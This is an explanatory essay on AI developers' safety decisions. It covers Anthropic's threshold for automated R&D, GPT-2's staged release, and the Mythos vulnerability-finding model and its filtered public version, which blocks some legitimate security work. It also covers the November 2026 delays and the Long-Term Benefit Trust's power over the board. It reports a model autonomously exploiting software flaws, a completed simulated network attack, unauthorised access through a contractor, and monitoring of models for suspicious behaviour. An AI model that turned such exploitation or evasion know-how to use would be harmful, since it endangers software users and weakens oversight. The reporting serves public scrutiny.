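Anthropic has changed the definition repeatedly. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up the work but another bottleneck keeps progress steady. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing process, and steady progress need not be one. It admits that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize", or turn into something measurable.

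In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report with access to the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but that the company may plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, according to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, a difference far too small for anyone to measure. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

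In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. In an amended version on 2 November, which Zinner compared with the original, the company added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it stated that it had made "a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

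The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected acceleration. This is reasonable, since by the time an acceleration appears in test results, the research behind it is over. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the forecasts.

Shortly before the shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The prospectus and the policy together settle which part. It is the company's own plan for automated research and development, which commits Anthropic to:

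- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the best-equipped attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining its internal workings;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants;
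- report on all of this in Risk Reports, with outside review.

Some of this was under way or finished before the determination. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and reached its jailbreak target in October. The recommendations for the whole industry at the same threshold go much further, calling on a developer to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, that its own chief executive could not get round the controls, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic does not have to make that argument when it meets the threshold. This fits the reasoning behind version 3.0, because a company can more easily admit to crossing a threshold when the admission requires little of it. It also means the admission does more to inform outsiders than to change what the company does.

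The determination also doesn't automatically trigger the promises of delay. They apply only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and if it also has either a clear lead or rivals with strong safeguards. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei has since described American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind.

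Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down. At the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to secure the weights and improve its work on alignment. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called these steps voluntary and said he hoped to formalise them over time. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months earlier, so it remained free to decide when to resume the paused work.

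## How has responsibility changed what is released, to whom and when?

Developers held models back for safety reasons years before any of them published a framework. The first well-known case was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full until November. Dario Amodei, an author of the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, both took part and later co-founded Anthropic.

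### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. Given the opening of a news report, the model could continue it for several paragraphs in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abuse. It therefore published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It called this approach staged release, which meant releasing a weak version first, watching how people used it, and then deciding about the next.

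| Release date in 2019 | Size of the model (parameters) |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Before releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 publicly, OpenAI shared them with outside researchers under legal agreements. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for a particular ideology. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest version's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. When OpenAI released the last version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse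 so far", but admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates of Brown University, released a replica of the largest version, which they had built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

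Their copy illustrates a limit on any delay. If a developer holds a model back for a time D, and somebody else needs a time L to build and release an equivalent, the public gains only the shorter of the two:

T = min(D, L)

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for almost nine months, but others released a copy after about six, so the last eleven weeks of waiting protected hardly anyone. Even without the copy, the final stage of the release would probably have mattered little, because readers in the Cornell study found the largest model's text barely more credible than text from the version already public.

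The absence of misuse does not prove the critics right, since an effective precaution would have the same result. But even after OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, no wave of propaganda was traced to it. People have since used much stronger models to write many spam and phishing messages, so OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but expected it several years too early.

No law required OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-2, and the company was not yet selling language models to customers who might have asked for a delay. Ordinary tests would not have prompted it either, because they measured how well the model predicted text and answered questions. Researchers in the field customarily published everything. The most likely explanation is therefore OpenAI's sense of responsibility or a desire for publicity. Headlines about a model too dangerous to release did bring publicity, and OpenAI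 lost little by waiting except goodwill among researchers.

### The first Claude

Anthropic gave up much more in 2022, when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring and kept it for safety research instead of selling it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, it explained that it did not want to speed up AI progress and that it began to offer Claude only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. It feared starting a race among companies to release chatbots. No filter could have prevented that harm, because it would have come from competitors' reactions rather than from how people used the model.

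OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About two months later it had 100 million users, by one widely quoted estimate. Google's managers treated ChatGPT as an emergency, and by February both Google and Microsoft had announced chatbots. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, roughly a year after training it.

The race started anyway, delayed by some months at most. Anthropic had correctly predicted how a good public chatbot would affect the industry, but it could hold back only its own. It may even have contributed to the race without releasing that chatbot. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in The Atlantic, reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to hurry ChatGPT out. If so, a developer that wants to avoid provoking its rivals has to keep its model's existence secret from them, which is very hard when they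 all recruit from the same few hundred specialists.

Anthropic used some of the delay to develop constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and published it in December 2022. An ordinary company might also have spent a few months testing such an unfamiliar product. But it would hardly have kept a finished chatbot off the market for fear of spurring on its competitors, when no law required this and no customer had asked for it. Of the decisions described here, this one is the hardest to explain by self-interest. It also had the least visible benefit, since OpenAI took the position in the consumer market that Anthropic had left open.

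### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what people might do with it. Quartz (2026) reported the company's claim that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own better than all but the most skilled human researchers. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers never intended, such as handing over passwords. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In its 7 April announcement, which Willison (2026) quoted, the company argued that such abilities would soon spread, potentially to people not committed to using them safely.

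The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the result is better evidence of what the model could do to a neglected small business than to a well-guarded bank.

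Finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters a great deal who looks first. Security researchers have long practiced coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and give them time to fix it, often 90 days, before telling everyone else. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced with the model, extended this practice from single flaws to a tool that finds thousands of them. Anthropic would give the model to defenders before the public.

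#### Who got access, and what they found

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorgan Chase, several security companies and the Linux Foundation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. Other organisations that maintain important software brought the total to about 50. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and allowed the partners to use the model only for defence.

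Partners used the model mainly to search their own code. Most reported finding bugs more than ten times faster than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One bank used the model to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Partners also had the model write patches, check new software before release and stage mock attacks on their systems.

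Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, Anthropic found 23,019 issues and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. Anthropic and six outside security firms then checked 1,752 of these serious issues and confirmed over 90 per cent. Even if the rest of the list was less accurate, thousands of the flaws were probably real.

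Repairs went far more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The maintainers had fixed 97 of them, or 6 per cent (Cloud Security Alliance, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many maintainers are volunteers, who have to understand each report, reproduce the fault, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. The backlog then grew. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

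These figures understate what Glasswing achieved because they leave out the partners' own products, which paid engineers could start fixing at once. But a head start protects people only if somebody fixes the flaw and users install the fix. Anthropic acknowledged in May that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. In the open-source code that much of the internet runs on, many flaws have been found during the head start so far, but comparatively few have been fixed.

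#### From restricted to general release

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect over 100 million people. It also wrote that opening Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require very robust safeguards against cyber misuse, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had.

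Seven days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly Anthropic had moved from deeming no existing safeguard sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic had said in June that the difficulty was making safeguards strong enough to stop an attacker and precise enough to let a defender through. It gave up on that precision for Fable 5 and blocked cybersecurity work altogether, which makes the release easier to reconcile with its earlier position.

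Classifiers examine each request to Fable 5. If one concerns cybersecurity or certain biological questions, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in its place, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* adds that the classifiers also look for chemistry, for attempts to build cutting-edge AI and for distillation, the practice of training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic paid outside hackers to look for ways round these filters before the launch. It released the same underlying model without some of the safeguards as Claude Mythos 5, which it did not regard as safe for general use. (A US government directive soon forced it to suspend both for a time.)

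Anthropic warned that the filters were imperfect and might interfere with legitimate work. A programmer testing the security of her own website, for example, could get answers from the weaker model instead. The delayed release also kept useful help from businesses. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to complete in one day a software task that Anthropic said would have taken a team two months by hand. Since April, businesses outside Glasswing had gone without this kind of help because of a cyber ability most of them didn't want to use. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was releasing the non-cyber capabilities first while it continued to work on general cyber uses.

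The June release came nine weeks after the April announcement. Amodei later gave a figure of four months, presumably counting from before the announcement, when the company already had the model and was deciding what to do with it.

#### Was the danger real, and would others have done the same?

Some critics doubted that Mythos was special. The security company AISLE gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and many of the models spotted them too. This shows that analysing the right piece of code does not require a frontier model. But the experiment did not test whether the small models could find those few lines among millions, as Mythos had done with little help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's warnings fear-based marketing. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection would deserve attention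 whoever made it, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is.

The dangers of GPT-2 were predictions, whereas by May Anthropic could point to thousands of specific, confirmed flaws in software that people use every day.

The length of the head start is harder to judge. Measured by ability alone, it was a matter of weeks. At the end of April, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete the institute's simulated network attack, and OpenAI was already selling that model to the public with filters. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That forecast makes more sense as an estimate of when someone would offer such a model without safeguards. Until that happens, protection depends on the filters at a few companies,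 and each company's filters are less useful if another's are easy to get round.

No American law that April obliged Anthropic to withhold the model, and its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyber attacks. Any competent developer would have found the danger through ordinary testing, and many would probably have added filters. Large customers might even have wanted the release restricted, since banks and cloud companies would be the first targets. But neither testing nor customer pressure would clearly have led to the gift of credits or the months of work on other people's software. Glasswing also gave the largest software companies an early look at a product they might later buy, so it was probably good business too. This doesn't count against the project, but it makes Mythos weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than the Claude of 2022.

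Anthropic also decided who would be protected first. The initial partners were mostly large American companies, and a hospital in a country outside the programme had no claim to a place. Starting with widely used software is defensible, because fixing an operating system protects everyone who runs it. But those left out had no forum where they could argue for a different order.

### OpenAI's vetted access for security work

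OpenAI had handled the same problem differently two months before Anthropic's announcement. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as having High cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It sold the model to the public from the start and redirected risky-looking requests to an older model, much as Anthropic later did with Fable 5. It also opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security professionals who prove their identity get fewer refusals, and set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

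In April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less often, to the programme. It said it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Soon after Altman's remark about marketing, OpenAI restricted the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a smaller group that defends critical systems.

Anthropic at first gave its model only to institutions it chose, while OpenAI let individuals apply for access and withheld only the dangerous uses from the public. OpenAI's method serves lone researchers and volunteer maintainers better, and it withholds less from customers while they wait. But it depends more heavily on identity checks, which reveal very little about what a person intends, and on filters that have to work from the first day. A short list of partners seems safer, but unauthorised users can still get in. Bloomberg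 News reported in April that a small group of them had reached Mythos through a contractor's systems.

The two companies had moved much closer by June, when both were selling a filtered model to the public and a less restricted one to defenders they had vetted. A written rule led OpenAI to its restriction, while Anthropic used its own discretion and reached a stricter one. That two competitors with different rules came to nearly the same arrangement suggests that the evidence of danger mattered more than either company's idea of its own responsibility.

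### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Press accounts of Anthropic's announcement on 30 November differ on what the company postponed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, while Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training. The passages that these and other accounts quote from Dario Amodei's essay show that he announced several separate measures with different conditions.

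| What waits | Until when | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | January instead of November, at least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| General release of new frontier models | No date given | Its misuse classifiers reach the standard it thinks stronger models need |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | No date given | Further testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
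| Use of each new frontier model in research on better models | 14 days after training | None beyond the wait, which is an experiment and may grow longer |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Further training and testing follow, so a model that begins pretraining in January will not reach customers for some time. The six weeks therefore affect a model that nobody can yet buy, while the pause in releases affects models that Anthropic has already trained, and the company could end either one separately.

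Anthropic wants the training delay for work on security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei wrote that the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern about one. Anthropic paused releases because it examined its classifiers and found them not good enough for the models it meant to release. Any developer that tests its classifiers might decide the same, but one that has set no threshold for them might not notice the problem.

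*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in recent months the company had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that over 100 more were following. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that those moving include several of the most senior leaders of capabilities work, and that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The transfers may outlast the delay, since a training run can start quickly but a researcher who has spent half a year on safeguards needs time to return to her old project.

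#### How much time it buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, but that describes what Anthropic gives up. The benefit to everyone else depends on how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. The median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, is that the training delay sets them back by only two or three days, though the group thinks its model somewhat understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

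The figure is small compared with six weeks because Anthropic's researchers keep working during that time, using the models they already have. When pretraining begins, they can apply what they have learned in the meantime, so the resulting model may be better than the one they would have started in November.

The 14-day wait acts on the research itself and would do more. If the company kept to it throughout AI's takeover of AI research, Lifland's group expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day one. During each wait, research continues with the best model already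 in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two analyses roughly agree, but they share a model, so neither independently confirms the other. Forecasts of this kind are very uncertain, and the reasoning in these analyses about why a pause at one point does so little is sounder than their exact numbers.

Rivals limit the benefit further. Constantin notes that, a day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. If competitors carry on, a six-week delay at one company affects who leads more than when the technology arrives. Anthropic can reliably gain only a better-protected and perhaps better-aligned model of its own.

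#### Investors and the cost of caution

Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Ortutay reports that they closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, at $106.45. A South Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), says the company's market value rose by about $190 billion, to $1.42 trillion.

The same report offers explanations for the rise other than investors rewarding caution. The shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, which attracted bargain hunters, and technology shares rose broadly that Monday, with Google's parent Alphabet up 7.4 per cent. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had discovered weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which drew attention to its technical strength. One day's trading is too little evidence to separate these causes, but it does show that a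 newly listed company could announce a delay to its next model without its share price immediately collapsing, which many people would have doubted.

No customer is known to have asked for the training delay, no law required it, and by Amodei's account no failed test prompted it. It looks like the nearest thing since 2022 to a decision made from responsibility alone. But in the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another reader replied that faking a delay so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement, because they do not know what Anthropic had scheduled for November. The company has brought in evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation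 SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, with access like an employee's, and they might be able to find out.

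## Who inside the company can overrule its leaders?

Dario Amodei called Anthropic's November delays voluntary, so he can end them unless someone else at the company has the power to stop him. In an ordinary company, the board of directors has that power because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. Shareholders elect the directors, so the people who profit from the company ultimately control it. Anthropic, however, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors can pursue more than profit. Most of them can be chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

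### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who had tried to protect its community-minded character from eBay, a minority shareholder. He held that directors of a for-profit company could not openly reject the aim of increasing its value to shareholders. Three years later Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC), partly for companies that want to pursue a public benefit alongside profit.

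Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. In its October 2026 share filing, Anthropic still names responsible AI development as that benefit.

The statute assigns no weights to these interests. A director satisfies it by making a decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Suppose Anthropic's board could release a model now and earn an extra $5 billion this year, or test it for three more months. Either choice would almost certainly be lawful. The PBC form protects a board that chooses more testing from shareholders who want faster profits, but it does not require the board to make that choice.

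Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need a minimum holding. In an unlisted PBC, the plaintiffs must together own 2 per cent of the shares. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic (2026) reported for its May funding round, that was about $19 billion. In a listed company, they need 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares. Going public therefore made Anthropic far easier to sue over its purpose, although a plaintiff would still face the lenient standard for directors' decisions. Since 2020 the statute has also provided that a director's own shareholding is not by itself a conflict of interest.

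A person harmed by Claude could not bring such a case. A PBC's public benefit purpose does not give its directors a duty to the public, which largely answers Perrigo's question about whether the public could sue Anthropic's directors. No state official supervises a PBC's purpose the way attorneys general supervise charities. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law requires it to send that report only to shareholders.

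Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit corporation form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to put those interests first. It created the trust to provide that accountability and incentive.

### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) owns one Class T share in Anthropic, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove most of the board. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the original design let the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised set amounts of money. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four.

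According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Anthropic says the trustees choose their successors "in consultation with" the company, so its leaders can comment on candidates but have no vote. None of the trustees has a financial stake in Anthropic.

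Four of the five positions had occupants in late October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
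- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October.

All four trustees know how to run or advise large institutions, but none built his reputation in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, was among the first five trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI safety institute. After reading the share filing closely, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". This weakness would matter most in a technical dispute, where the trustees would have to choose between the judgement of the company's researchers and that of outsiders.

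Version 3.2 of the RSP, of April 2026, gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. It also formally required regular briefings for the trust. The certificate of incorporation entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. In Bovens's terms, the trust is a forum, and the consequence it can impose is a change of directors.

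The trust has no authority over Anthropic's day-to-day management or strategy, according to the company filing cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026). A few days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, had described the trust as able to block important decisions. Both descriptions can be right if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

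For much of 2026 those directors could not have blocked anything by themselves. The trust had four sitting directors after it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April. One of the others, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, when loops described the board. The other three seats belonged to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative, and the certificate then in force let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break ties. So for more than four months he could have won a vote against all the trust's directors, because the trustees had been slow to fill a seat.

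### Can shareholders overrule the trust?

The best-known criticism of the trust came in 2024, when the trust controlled a minority of the board. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic's shareholders could apparently overrule, alter or abolish the trust, and that the company had published too little for anyone to know how easily. The post also argued that outsiders had no reason to count on the trust until Anthropic showed that the trust could do something shareholders disliked.

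Anthropic answered that the trust is an experiment and needs a way to correct mistakes. It expected the trustees to agree most changes with the board or shareholders. But a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. This is a sensible precaution against trustees who prove incompetent or want to wreck the company. However, it lets the people whose financial interests the trust was supposed to counterbalance overrule it, so the trust's ability to restrain them depends almost entirely on the size of the required majority.

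A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, supplied some of the numbers from documents filed in Delaware. In the trust's later stage, a change needed either 85 per cent of the voting power or the support of 75 per cent of the founders' voting shares together with large majorities of the investors'. The online reference site Longterm Wiki gives the same percentages. The post reports finding nothing worse than expected, and a slightly more positive view of the trust as a result. An 85 per cent vote was hard to assemble, since holders of little more than 15 per cent could defeat it. The other route was easier, because the founders and the largest investors knew one another and could agree among themselves.

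Anthropic has since amended the certificate. By October 2026, loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the trust, and converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which neither the company nor the trustees had published. A voting agreement that might tell the trustees how to use their share was also private. Anthropic was asking outsiders to rely on a safeguard while keeping the terms for removing it secret, which was hard to justify for a company that says its purpose concerns all of humanity.

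### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

Anthropic filed its registration statement (S-1) on 26 October 2026. It set the share price on 18 November, trading began on Nasdaq the next day, and the sale closed on 20 November with every share sold, including the extra ones reserved for the banks (Anthropic, 2026). The listing created a structure with five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
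|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
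| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The amendments to the filing did not alter this division of power. Zinner found in the final prospectus the same 50.1 per cent for the founders and the same board majority for the trust that Lichtenberg had found in the first version. Anthropic had put about 5 per cent of its stock into the Public Benefit Fund, which it can use for charitable giving. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that this had risen to 6.5 per cent in the final prospectus, but the fund's shares have no votes.

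The main change was the extra votes for the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes before, and that the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. Without the votes their position would have been weak, since Dario Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

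The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decides almost everything else that goes to shareholders. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of it, so buyers of ordinary shares cannot change a result "regardless of how they vote", according to the filing. Issuing more stock does not reduce the founders' percentage. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares, so outside investors have real influence only when the founders disagree. The founders' voting power, unlike the trust's, lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders then control the general vote.

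Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because a second group, with no financial stake, elects most of the board.

The sale also changed who is most likely to defeat the trust. Critics in 2024 worried about investors, whose votes now matter very little. Amazon and Google, with 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock after the offering, have no general vote, though their supply contracts give them other kinds of influence. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year of September 2026. Zinner points out that the existence of these contract rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. Still, with bills of that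 size, Anthropic would find a long halt in sales very expensive, whoever elects its directors.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Lichtenberg estimates that each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion in total at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, which reduces their personal financial motive but still leaves them with about $4 billion each.

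The founders and the trust do check each other on whether the company can give up its PBC status. Under Delaware law, the board must propose this and a majority of the votes must approve it, as with other changes to the company's certificate. The founders have the votes, but they would also need at least one of the trust's four directors to get the proposal through a full board.

### If the trust wanted to stop a release

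Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in two weeks. The trustees have been briefed, think the filters against misuse are too weak, and want the company to wait, but the founders disagree.

The trustees cannot simply forbid the release, because the RSP leaves that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They could request an outside review of the Risk Report, but that would not entitle them to delay the release during the review. If Anthropic relied on marginal risk to justify the release, the trust would have to approve the report, but Anthropic wrote that requirement and can revise it.

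So the trustees would have to act through the board. With all seven seats filled, the board would have four directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the founders, two of whom are the Amodeis. Four votes would be enough to order a delay, and to dismiss the chief executive if he refused. The trust would need all four of its directors to vote together, because the founders would win if they persuaded one of them.

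The trustees could not tell their directors how to vote. Each director owes duties to the company as a whole and has to use their own judgement, and one might honestly think the filters are good enough. The trustees could then remove that director and elect another, but they would have to find a willing candidate, who would need time to understand the dispute. According to Zinner, they would also need additional approval to fill one of the four seats.

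The trust would probably fail to stop a release that was two weeks away unless its directors already agreed with it. It would have a much better chance if the release were six months away. It could also act after the release, since Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents and can withdraw one from sale, but by then someone might have used the model to do the harm.

If the trust's directors stayed united, the founders could not use their 50.1 per cent to vote them out, because the general vote does not cover those seats. The founders would have to persuade the employees to help them overrule the trust, so the employees would decide the outcome, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 even though they had no formal vote.

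### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

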